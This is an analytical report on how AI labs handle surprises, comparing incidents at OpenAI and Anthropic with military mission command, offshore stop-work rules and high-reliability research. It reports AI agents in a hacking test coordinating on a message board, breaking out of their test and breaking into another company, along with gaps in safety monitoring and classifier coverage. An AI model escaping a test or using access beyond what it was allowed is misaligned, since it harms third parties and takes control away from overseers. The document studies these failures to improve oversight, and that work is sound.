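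OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, it requires monitoring during any use with tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which helps explain why a lab might have left some of its work unmonitored.

The most useful change may be a rule that requires far fewer resources. After the most serious alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the June test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule will interrupt harmless work, particularly in hacking tests, where almost everything looks suspicious. If that happens often, tired staff may get into the habit of finding quick reasons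 to dismiss alerts.

Outsiders checked some of this. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman describe spending three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on July 21 and finding several new ones. By late October, OpenAI had several layers of automated checks, with people responding at the final stage, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

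Reactions to the pause were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who saw it as a positive sign and argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing a delay in advance. The article also lists several safety leaders who had recently left the company. Such departures are a greater risk for a lab that relies on experienced responders than for one that relies on written rules, although a lab still needs people to apply those rules.

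### November 2026: a delay without an incident

Anthropic's latest change of course is unusual because the company denies that anything went wrong. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said the delay was not caused by a security incident or a credible concern about one. The company has also paused model launches, and it will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

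Anthropic has not confirmed that weekend's rumours that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some experts think they were overblown. The general warning was already public. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and on November 10 the company had announced that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives a similar reason, writing that AI is overtaking people in one field after another and that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

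Anthropic is also moving staff to safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The transfers should shorten the lead time of the safety work, though this will take a while, since someone who is good at pretraining is not automatically good at security. They also slow down the next model, which gives the safety work more time.

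Six weeks is short compared with Anthropic's general security project, which began with a target almost fourteen months away and in mid-January will still be more than five months from that date. The delay may let the company finish the most urgent parts, but it can't replace the project. Amodei defends the six-week limit by arguing that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of that length gives up a good part of a lead.

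As a last measure, Anthropic will run an experiment: after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The arithmetic from the one-day review gives a rough estimate of how much the extra time could help. A lab that ran 2,300 audit sessions a day for 14 days would have 32,200 sessions and a 96 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, compared with 21 percent after one day. With 60 days, the lab could be about as confident of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 46,000 sessions. These estimates hold only if the audit can provoke the behaviour at all and Anthropic uses the time for testing. As Lotz describes it, the wait also covers only one use of the model, so staff could still give it other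 work on the first day.

Most of the criticism in the press came before the announcement. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Amodei's proposals partly answer these critics, but 14 days is unlikely to satisfy them, as is an essay that calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Investors were happier, and the shares rose about 7 percent.

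Amodei has long argued that responsible steps by one lab push others to follow. Neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions a matching step by another lab, but both wrote on the day of the announcement. The closest parallel is OpenAI's pause in August, which came earlier and had a different cause.

### How much did preparation matter?

| | Stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Delay, November 2026 |
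|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Better results on weapons-related tasks in February | Hacking tests from February | Signs in late May, alert on June 27 | General acceleration, no incident |
| Time to first decision | At most 3 months | At most 6 weeks | Same day (to continue); 22 more days to stop | Unclear; 20 days after the threshold announcement |
| Who decided | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's leadership | On-call staff in June, security responders in July | Anthropic's leadership |
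| Prepared | Classifiers, bounties, security controls | Vetting of trusted users, misuse classifiers | Security alerts; monitors that were not running on the test | Roadmap, some earlier staff transfers |
| Improvised | Very little | The consortium | Most of the investigation and the shutdown | Large staff transfers, the 14-day wait |
| Missed | Weapons other than biological ones, at first | Risks from internal use | What the early signs meant | Security not ready for the next model |

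Preparation clearly determined the speed of the response in 2025, when Anthropic could switch on safeguards it had been developing since the year before. It also explains much of the speed at Hugging Face, where the alert system already existed. The one avoidable delay there came from not having a suitable model ready. Preparation explains part of the speed with Mythos Preview, since Anthropic knew how to limit a model to some customers but had to build a coalition in a few weeks. Speed wasn't the issue in November, but Anthropic would have had less reason to wait if the security work had been finished.

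In three of the four cases, at least some of the fast work depended on something the organisation had built earlier. This suggests that preparation helped, but nobody can measure how much because the episodes can't be rerun with less of it. The labs also had an easier time in the two cases where they controlled the timing. Anthropic could have held Opus 4 or Mythos Preview for another month, whereas OpenAI had less control because its agents were already on somebody else's servers.

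The Hugging Face case shows that having the right tools is not enough. OpenAI had a working alarm, staff who responded to it, and monitors that could have caught the agents. But it had not switched on the monitors for some of its riskiest tests, and it had no clear rule for what staff should do when the model itself appeared to be the cause of an alert. It has since promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. A few people can write such rules in a few weeks. The task would have suited a roadmap, but OpenAI had not published one.

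### Surprises nobody hears about

Four cases from two companies are too few for much statistical analysis, and the companies supplied most of the facts. Even the outside investigation at OpenAI, by Wijk and colleagues, was limited. They spent six days on site, and OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of who at OpenAI decided what, and when, comes from the company itself.

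The investigators also admit that some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing were affected by concern that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. METR wants future investigations to determine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this could take weeks or months.

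Labs have handled other surprises more quietly. On July 20, the day before it disclosed its part in the break-in, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a different model, trained for long tasks. It said that limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and that it had used those failures to build new tests. This seems like a competent response. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed it but thought it was bad news that such a step should count as good news.

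Labs choose which of these incidents to disclose, and they have more reason to disclose the ones that end well or that outsiders already know about. When OpenAI found on July 5 that someone had taken over part of its research systems, it told the maker of the affected software the next day. The public learned about it only after the agents had broken into another company.

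## What does mission command teach about delegating decisions under surprise?

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had no clear rule for an alert that a model seemed to have caused. Armies have worked on a similar problem for two centuries, because an officer who meets something unexpected often can't wait for orders. Their answer is mission command, in which commanders set the purpose and subordinates choose the method. It suits an AI lab well when staff may need to stop something, but poorly when they are deciding whether to release a model.

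### From Jena to the US Army

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers came to think that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and should be free to act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, since each battle created a new situation. He gave his subordinates general instructions and left the tactics to them. The German army wrote this approach, known as *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888.

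Moltke, who is often quoted against planning, made an exception for getting the army to the war. His staff timetabled the railways in great detail, and in 1870 they moved more than 400,000 soldiers to the French frontier in under three weeks, which nobody could have improvised after war broke out. Modern War Institute's *Can Mission Command Actually Work* makes a similar point about the German campaign in France in 1940. The high command had planned it meticulously and trained its troops through the winter and spring beforehand, though admirers of the German army describe officers dashing across France on half-page orders.

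Moltke also had little choice about delegating. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, point out that the communications of his time made it unrealistic to send explicit orders throughout a battle. Staff at a lab can phone the chief executive, so this reason for delegating is weaker there. It still applies at night, when a few hundred AI agents can do a lot of damage while someone wakes the chief executive and explains the problem.

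### The seven principles

The US Army formally adopted mission command in 2012. Its rewritten manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

An army has to develop the first three before it needs them. Competence comes from schooling and repeated, realistic training. Trust must be mutual and mostly comes from shared experience. Shared understanding means people have a common picture of the situation and the purpose of the operation, and the Army warns that it fades unless people keep talking. OpenAI lacked it on July 5, when its incident leaders had not heard about the agents' message board.

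Commander's intent is a short statement of why the operation is happening and what the situation should look like at the end. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. A mission order sets the result each subordinate must achieve and leaves out the method.

Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then acting on the commander's intent and reporting as soon as possible. Before departing from the plan, a subordinate should ask whether the action furthers the intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting everyone else. Risk acceptance means that commanders weigh risks and take some of them, since waiting for perfect information can also be dangerous. They also have to support subordinates who make mistakes in good faith, particularly in training, where mistakes do less harm. A commander can delegate authority but remains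 responsible for what subordinates do with it.

### How a mission order works

Suppose a division is retreating across a river and orders one battalion to cover it. This invented order has four parts:

1. **Purpose:** Keep the enemy on the far bank until noon tomorrow, so that the division can get away.
2. **Resources:** The battalion gets an extra company of engineers and first call on the artillery.
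3. **Limits:** It may not blow up the main bridge without the division's permission, because another unit still has to cross.
4. **Reports:** It tells the division at once if the enemy gets across anywhere.

The order lets the battalion commander decide where to put the soldiers. If the enemy turns up with boats five miles downstream, the commander can move them there without asking. An officer ordered to guard the bridge might have stayed there.

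The limit on blowing up the bridge is a standard military arrangement called a reserved demolition. Armies delegate many decisions to the officer on the spot, but a senior commander may keep control of a single act that nobody can undo.

Subordinates should also explain how they intend to carry out the order. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked for his plan as early as possible. Six days later, Sherman replied with a plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Grant could see from the reply that Sherman understood the purpose. If Sherman had misunderstood it, Grant could have corrected him before anyone marched.

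### How good is the evidence?

Much of the Army's case for mission command consists of stories. When wind scattered 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily in 1943, small groups attacked whatever was nearby, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. But an army can always find cases in which initiative worked. As counterexamples, Hill and Niemi cite George Custer, whose initiative led to defeat at Little Bighorn, and Roman and Macedonian formations that would have fallen apart if their soldiers had made their own decisions.

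*Transforming Command* (Shamir, 2011), the best-known systematic comparison, studies how the US, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command, a German idea. Each began after a shock: defeat in Vietnam, a hard-won victory in the Falklands, and Israel's poor performance in the 1973 war and later in Lebanon. According to Field's *Review Essay* on the book, Shamir found a gap between theory and practice in all three armies because each fitted the idea to its own culture. Field also notes that Shamir tests the doctrine against about twenty years of recent wars in only 25 pages. All three armies chose mission command, so the comparison is better evidence of how hard it is to adopt than of whether it wins battles.

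Later American experience fits Shamir's finding. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) describes units in Iraq and Afghanistan that were formally decentralised, but whose headquarters could now see far more of the fighting and kept control. General Stephen Townsend admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". A lab could easily create the same problem by telling engineers they may halt a run and then questioning everyone who does.

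Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have tested decentralised teams in the laboratory. They used ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. Each player receives four of the 68 clues, so nobody can solve the plot alone.

Nissen and Leweling (2010), in *Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations*, ran 16 sessions with 68 people in four teams. In a hierarchy, a leader supervised four groups, each responsible for one question. A flat team had no leader, and anyone could work on anything. In some sessions, players could share only clues, while in others they could also share their best guesses. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean faster or more accurate performance.

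| What players could share | Flat: speed | Hierarchy: speed | Flat: accuracy | Hierarchy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues only | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Clues and best guesses | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| All sessions | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Overall, the flat teams were significantly faster than the hierarchies but not significantly more accurate. Their speed advantage came entirely from the sessions in which players could exchange guesses. Exchanging guesses improved accuracy in both kinds of team but slowed the hierarchies down a great deal.

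Powley and Nissen (2009), in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, used the same game with 136 graduate students, mostly military officers and government employees. They told some teams that their members were able and cooperative, and warned others to watch for "moles and free-riders". The flat teams that were told their members were able and cooperative were the fastest and most accurate. Among the warned teams, hierarchies were faster than flat teams and about as accurate. So delegating may not make a lab faster if its staff distrust each other.

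These experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear. Nissen and Leweling analysed 210 individual answers, but these came from only four teams, and teammates influence each other. Powley and Nissen found that hierarchies were faster when people distrusted each other, an odd result they want someone to replicate. A flat team also isn't quite mission command, because nobody in it sets a purpose or limits. The experiments support wide information sharing more directly than delegated authority.

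In a preliminary result from the same game, Leweling and Nissen (2007, *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*) found that teams that switched from a flat structure to a hierarchy did worse at first and then recovered. A lab that plans to centralise control in a crisis should therefore practise the switch.

### When should control move up?

Hill and Niemi argue that the Army should ask how much to delegate in each situation, rather than assume it will delegate as much as possible and then ask how to command. They want the person who understands the problem best to decide, whether that is an officer at the front or a staff officer far away. The Army partly agrees. In its manual, it tells commanders to adjust control to the risk, the training of their people and the need to coordinate, so an air assault needs tight control during the landing and less once troops are on the ground.

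Hill and Niemi offer four questions for deciding where control belongs. The answers differ sharply between two decisions that a lab may have to make about the same model:

| Question | Stop a test that looks wrong | Release the model |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is the decision cycle? | Minutes, because the agents keep working | The lab sets the deadline and can extend it |
| How complex is the problem? | One worrying sign may be enough | The lab needs evidence from many teams |
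| How costly is communication? | High at night, or if only one engineer knows the details | Low, because people have time to meet |
| What happens if the decision is wrong? | Usually a few lost hours | Possibly harm that nobody can undo |

The first decision belongs with the people watching the test and the second with senior leaders. The Army's general bias towards action therefore doesn't carry over. In its 1941 field manual, the Army told soldiers that neglecting an opportunity deserved harsher criticism than an error of judgement, which makes sense when the enemy can use any delay to dig in. The closest equivalent in a lab is the chance to launch before a competitor, where a habit of seizing opportunities would do the most harm.

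Soldiers also train together for longer than a lab's responders, who may have joined last month. Officers share years of schooling and a common professional language. Even if the people Anthropic is moving into safety work are very good, they and their new colleagues will need time to learn to predict each other's decisions.

A lab can easily put off practising delegated decisions. *Macro-Management in the Air Component* (Kimmelman and Cantrell, 2025) describes dozens of US Air Force exercises and other events from 2023 to 2025. When mission command came up at all, people treated it as a fallback for a temporary loss of communications. Kimmelman and Cantrell warn that subordinates would then have to act independently for the first time in a real war. They want commanders to agree in advance on who may decide what, and to let people practise and fail while the stakes are low. A lab that delegates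 only when its executives are unreachable is taking the same risk.

### The nuclear model

Control of nuclear weapons, by contrast, is highly centralised. Kimmelman and Cantrell note that under Air Force doctrine, nuclear operations are unsuited to decentralisation because they need consistency and uniformity. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, so a local commander may not launch one on their own judgment that it would serve the president's intent. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, and many other weapons have coded locks.

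The case for treating the release of a dangerous model this way is strong, especially if the lab publishes the weights, since it can't take back the copies. But central control protects mainly against subordinates. An American president doesn't need anyone's agreement to order a launch, and a chief executive who is determined to beat a competitor would be a similar weak point. A lab should therefore require a second approval from someone whose job doesn't depend on the launch date.

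The nuclear model would work poorly for everything else. If only the chief executive could stop a test, the agents would keep going until someone reached and convinced the chief executive.

### Many may stop, few may resume

A lab can combine the two models by letting many people stop an activity and only a few restart it. Offshore oil and gas companies in the United States already have to do this. Under rules the government adopted in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, anyone on a rig can stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the rig decides that the danger is over, and the company must record that decision in writing.

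A simple calculation shows why the two powers should be separate. Suppose ten people each have an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging a situation. If any of them could release a dangerous model alone, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If two specific people must both approve, the chance of a wrongful release falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400.

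The same effect is useful for stopping. If each of the ten has only a 30 percent chance of recognising a real danger, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. There will be more false alarms, but most will waste only a few hours. Real colleagues read the same dashboards and make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller in both cases.

People don't always use the authority they have. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon could stop the job, but the crew didn't do so after several warnings, and federal investigators listed that failure among the contributing causes of the blowout. Staff will also hesitate to stop work if restarting it takes a week of meetings, so the people who approve restarts should be on call too.

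The power to restart a system deserves as much attention as the power to stop it. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July, the agents were back on the internet within a day. Someone with separate authority over the restart could have asked why the agents had broken out the first time and whether they would try again. Stopping a system can also do damage, for instance by shutting down a defensive tool or wiping evidence, so responders need to know how to stop each one safely.

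### A sample order for a safety team

In this invented case, a tester discovers at 6 p.m. on a Friday that a new model can recover old passwords from log files and use them. Nobody expected this, and about 400 agents running the same model are due to work on coding tasks all weekend. The head of safety sends this order to a team of six:

> The model has used a recovered password in a test, and we don't know whether any of the 400 agents has done the same. Your purpose is to keep the model out of every system we haven't given it access to, and to find out what it has already reached. By 9 a.m. on Monday, I want every agent accounted for and every exposed password replaced. If you have to choose, containment comes before preserving evidence, and both come before the weekend's coding work. You have the reserved computing power and a security engineer on call, and you can bring in two people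 from any team. You may stop any run of this model, cut its network access, cancel passwords and lock staff out of the model without asking. You don't need to be certain, and I will defend any stop you make in good faith. Ask the duty executive and me before you restart anything you have stopped, give the model new access, delete logs or copies of the model, or shut down a service that customers use. If that service is leaking data, shut it down first and then call us. Send me your plan by 7 p.m., then an update at 10 p.m. and every morning and evening. Call at once if an agent has used a password outside the test or touched another company's systems. If you can't reach us, leave stopped runs stopped and keep trying.

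The order doesn't specify how to search the logs or which agents to check first, because the team knows more about that than the head of safety does. Like Grant's request to Sherman, the request for a plan by 7 p.m. lets the head of safety find out after an hour, instead of on Monday, if the team has misunderstood the purpose.

The ranking of priorities is probably the most useful line, because someone will eventually have to choose between cutting off an agent immediately and leaving it running for ten minutes to see what it does. Without the ranking, a security engineer and an alignment researcher could reasonably make opposite choices.

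A lab can test an order like this before it needs it. It can give each team member the same few situations, such as an agent that has opened a customer's file but copied nothing, and ask them separately whether they would stop the agent, call someone or keep watching. If their answers differ, the lab can discuss why and then rewrite the order or give the team more practice.

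## What does research on high-reliability organisations say about making sense of surprise?

A good order is little use to a team that misreads the situation. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board and still let the test run, because odd traffic is normal in a hacking test. Much of the research on sensemaking, or how people work out what is happening as they act, concerns high-reliability organisations (HROs). This research explains well why people miss warnings, but there is less evidence that a company can become safer by copying the habits of an aircraft carrier's crew, especially if the company changes its technology every few months.

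### The Berkeley studies

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have a catastrophic accident however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee, and they are tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A well-known example of such an accident is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

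A group at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied organisations that could have had such accidents but mostly hadn't. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she and her colleagues began with the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They used close case studies because they knew too little about these places to write a useful questionnaire.

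Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, and most stay in the job for years. Aircraft carriers operate with much smaller safety margins and far less experienced people. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report that almost the whole crew changes every 40 months and that no manual explains how all the jobs fit together. They think the turnover helps because somebody is always new, so nearly everyone is teaching or learning, and newcomers keep questioning how things are done.

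Their most striking figures concern the cables that catch landing planes. For each landing, the crew must set the cables' four engines to match the aircraft's weight and speed, while as many as a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987, crews on the USS *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Veterans guessed that crews across the entire fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

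The cause of this record is harder to establish. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that researchers had never agreed on what counts as an HRO. One early test was whether an organisation could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. An airline with 100,000 safe flights and five crashes would pass, though few people would consider it safe. Roberts concedes that most studies still start with organisations the researchers already consider reliable. Without a matching group of unreliable ones, nobody can tell which habits made these organisations reliable.

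### Five principles

In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five principles.

*Preoccupation with failure* means treating any lapse as a possible sign of something worse. The Field Guide's summary of *Organizing for High Reliability* mentions a sailor who reported losing a tool. The report grounded all the aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation.

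*Reluctance to simplify* means considering several explanations before settling on one. The political scientist Paul Schulman found that departments at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had different views of the plant and argued over proposed changes before anyone made them.

*Sensitivity to operations* is close attention to what the system is doing right now, like that of the people listening to the cable settings.

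*Commitment to resilience* means preparing to cope with surprises that nobody prevented. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes teams that practise combining familiar procedures in new ways and forming new groups at short notice.

*Deference to expertise* means letting whoever understands the problem best make the decisions, whatever their rank. Dietterich adds that high-reliability organisations spread news of an anomaly widely, hoping to reach someone who recognises it.

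The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on the US nuclear forces, whose safety record appeared superb. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes how, one night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned this alarm into the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. They were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

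In this case an extra safeguard created the danger. Sagan also found that the military had strong reasons to play down such events, which made it harder to learn from them. Outsiders could easily mistake luck for reliability. Labs have been running highly capable models for a few years at most, so a clean record would be even weaker evidence of their reliability.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories. An organisation starts with good habits, but people gradually find shortcuts. These shortcuts do no harm until an emergency forces everyone to work closely together again, which they can no longer do. This explanation fits many accidents but is hard to disprove, because after any accident one can say that the organisation had already stopped being reliable.

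Even alert staff will miss some dangers that nobody yet understands. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the airliner fuselage that tore open over Hawaii in 1988 to argue that some failures don't come from errors and can't be foreseen, even in principle. Careful engineers can still rely on a theory that turns out to be wrong. This is presumably more common with a technology as new as frontier AI.

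### Mann Gulch: when nobody understood the solution

Weick's best-known case is a forest fire in Montana. On August 5, 1949, fifteen smokejumpers parachuted into Mann Gulch and met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone. Their radio broke on landing. They expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. They collected their equipment, ate supper and set off. One of them took photographs.

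The foreman, Wag Dodge, then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards ahead of them. He turned the crew round and led them up a steep slope through tall, dry grass. The flames were soon 30 feet high and advancing at 610 feet a minute. Dodge shouted to the others to drop their tools. He lit a second fire in front of them and told them to lie down in its ashes, where nothing would be left to burn, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, two men escaped through a gap in the ridge, and thirteen died.

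Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, argues that the Mann Gulch fire crew lost their understanding of the fire and their organisation at the same time, and that each loss made the other worse. While they believed they were facing a "10:00 fire", one they could contain by 10:00 the next morning, they could find an innocent explanation for what they saw. For example, a colleague taking pictures suggested to them that the fire wasn't serious.

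Meanwhile, the crew was no longer working in its usual roles. The second in command, William Hellman, normally walked at the back, where he repeated orders and checked that everyone had understood. While Dodge was scouting and eating, Hellman led the crew, so nobody did his usual job and the line spread out. Dodge then ordered the men to drop their tools, which Weick thinks made them doubt they were still a fire crew.

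The escape fire therefore made no sense to them. It looked like another fire in their only way out, and Dodge, the foreman who had lit it, was a man they barely knew, shouting over the noise. He seems to have invented the method on the spot. Hellman apparently rejected it, which can't have encouraged the others to use it.

Weick concludes that Dodge could improvise because he knew fires so well, but that his solution was useless to people who couldn't follow his thinking. Weick wants crew members to know each other's roles well enough that each can mentally play all of them if the team breaks up. He also wants them to talk constantly, report honestly and avoid being too sure that they have seen this kind of event before. Much of this has to happen before the emergency. Weick cites research in which the best airline captains used a new crew's first meeting to settle whatever the airline had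 left undefined, and spent little time on routine tasks.

A response team that a lab assembles from several departments for one day is much like this crew. If the security engineer suddenly cuts off a cluster of machines, the alignment researcher needs to know whether that is part of the plan or another symptom of the problem.

The evidence is thinner than Weick's confident account suggests. He reanalysed a book by Norman Maclean, who began his research 27 years after the fire. Thirteen of the sixteen men left no account of their thoughts, so the claim that dropping their tools shook their identity is a guess. The two survivors who went back to the site with Maclean misremembered parts of the escape. The blog post *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015) asks whether the theory and advice built on Mann Gulch have a reliable basis.

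A simpler explanation is that nobody had taught the crew about escape fires and they had seconds to decide. The Forest Service later adopted the technique and gave crews backup radios. Both explanations lead to much the same advice for a lab, which is to practise unusual moves together before anyone has to rely on them, though that won't prevent every such disaster. Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, return to Weick's ideas after a 2013 fire in Arizona that killed 19 firefighters.

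### Columbia: a routine problem

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing 81.9 seconds after lift-off. NASA had 16 days to change its mind, compared with minutes for the men at Mann Gulch.

The original design rules did not allow the space shuttle's external tank to shed foam, but photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that with each safe landing, NASA came to see foam loss less as a danger and more as a repair job between flights. Managers classed it as "in-family", meaning a problem that NASA had seen before and believed it understood.

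They had a chance to reconsider in October 2002, when a large piece came off the same part of another shuttle's tank. Photo analysts wanted to record it as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier loss it knew of from that part. NASA would then have had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers commissioned a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight. NASA was trying to launch a space station module by February 19, 2004, and had no slack in the schedule.

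The analysts had never seen such a large piece of foam hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, according to Spaceflight Now, so they asked for images of *Columbia* in orbit. NASA (2013) notes in a case study that formal procedures for requesting images from the military had long existed, but people had rarely used them. Managers dropped the request. They wanted engineers to show that the damage was serious before they would ask for images, which the engineers could not do without the images.

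The assessment team fell back on a computer model that engineers had calibrated with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller. SpaceRef reports that an assessment on January 18 placed the strike near where the wing's leading edge meets the body, but the summary two days later left this out. The foam had made a hole in the leading edge.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked about foam mostly because it might affect the next launch. She wrote to a colleague that the earlier case for flying with the problem "was lousy then and still is". On February 1, hot gas entered the wing as *Columbia* returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

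By not getting images, NASA gave up its chance to find out whether they could have helped save the crew. Furniss reports that the board's chairman told Congress it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome, although the final report described a rescue that might have worked.

Experts had more than a week for the assessment, but their conclusion depended on a category that managers had chosen years earlier. A lab can make this less likely by writing down, next to anything it calls routine, what would make it stop being routine. This could have been the size of the piece for foam, and it could be any message from one agent to another for a hacking test. A rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit would also have helped NASA's engineers, who had to prove that their concern was justified.

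### Do these habits reduce errors?

The best data come from hospitals, where mistakes are common enough to count. Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned the five principles into a nine-question survey that asks nurses, for example, whether they discuss mistakes and how to learn from them. In a 2007 study of 1,685 nurses on 125 units in 13 hospitals, units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months.

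A second study that year covered 1,033 nurses on 78 units in 10 hospitals. These habits were more strongly linked to fewer reported medication errors where nurses trusted their manager, or where the unit used care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a condition. Alert nurses in Sutcliffe's own data seem to have done better with a plan, although Weick and Sutcliffe hold that planning for unexpected threats often makes things worse, according to CBS News' *Sense and Reliability*.

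Neither study was an experiment, so good management may explain both the alert nurses and the lower error counts. The bigger problem is that both studies counted reported errors. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more willing to talk about them. If one unit makes 40 errors and reports half of them, while another makes 60 and reports a quarter, the first will have 20 errors on record and the second 15. The second unit will look safer even though it made more errors.

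This bias would make the studies understate the benefit if alert units report more of their mistakes, or overstate it if some nurses gave flattering answers and also kept quiet about errors. The studies also provide no direct evidence about rare catastrophes. A lab should be equally careful with its own incident counts, since a rise after a safety campaign may reflect better reporting rather than more incidents.

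### The filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic switched on its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but for eleven months they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. These details come from the company's August risk report, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

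A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never saw this traffic. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low.

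Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and another 30 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring as long as Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts, since people read only a tiny part of the total.

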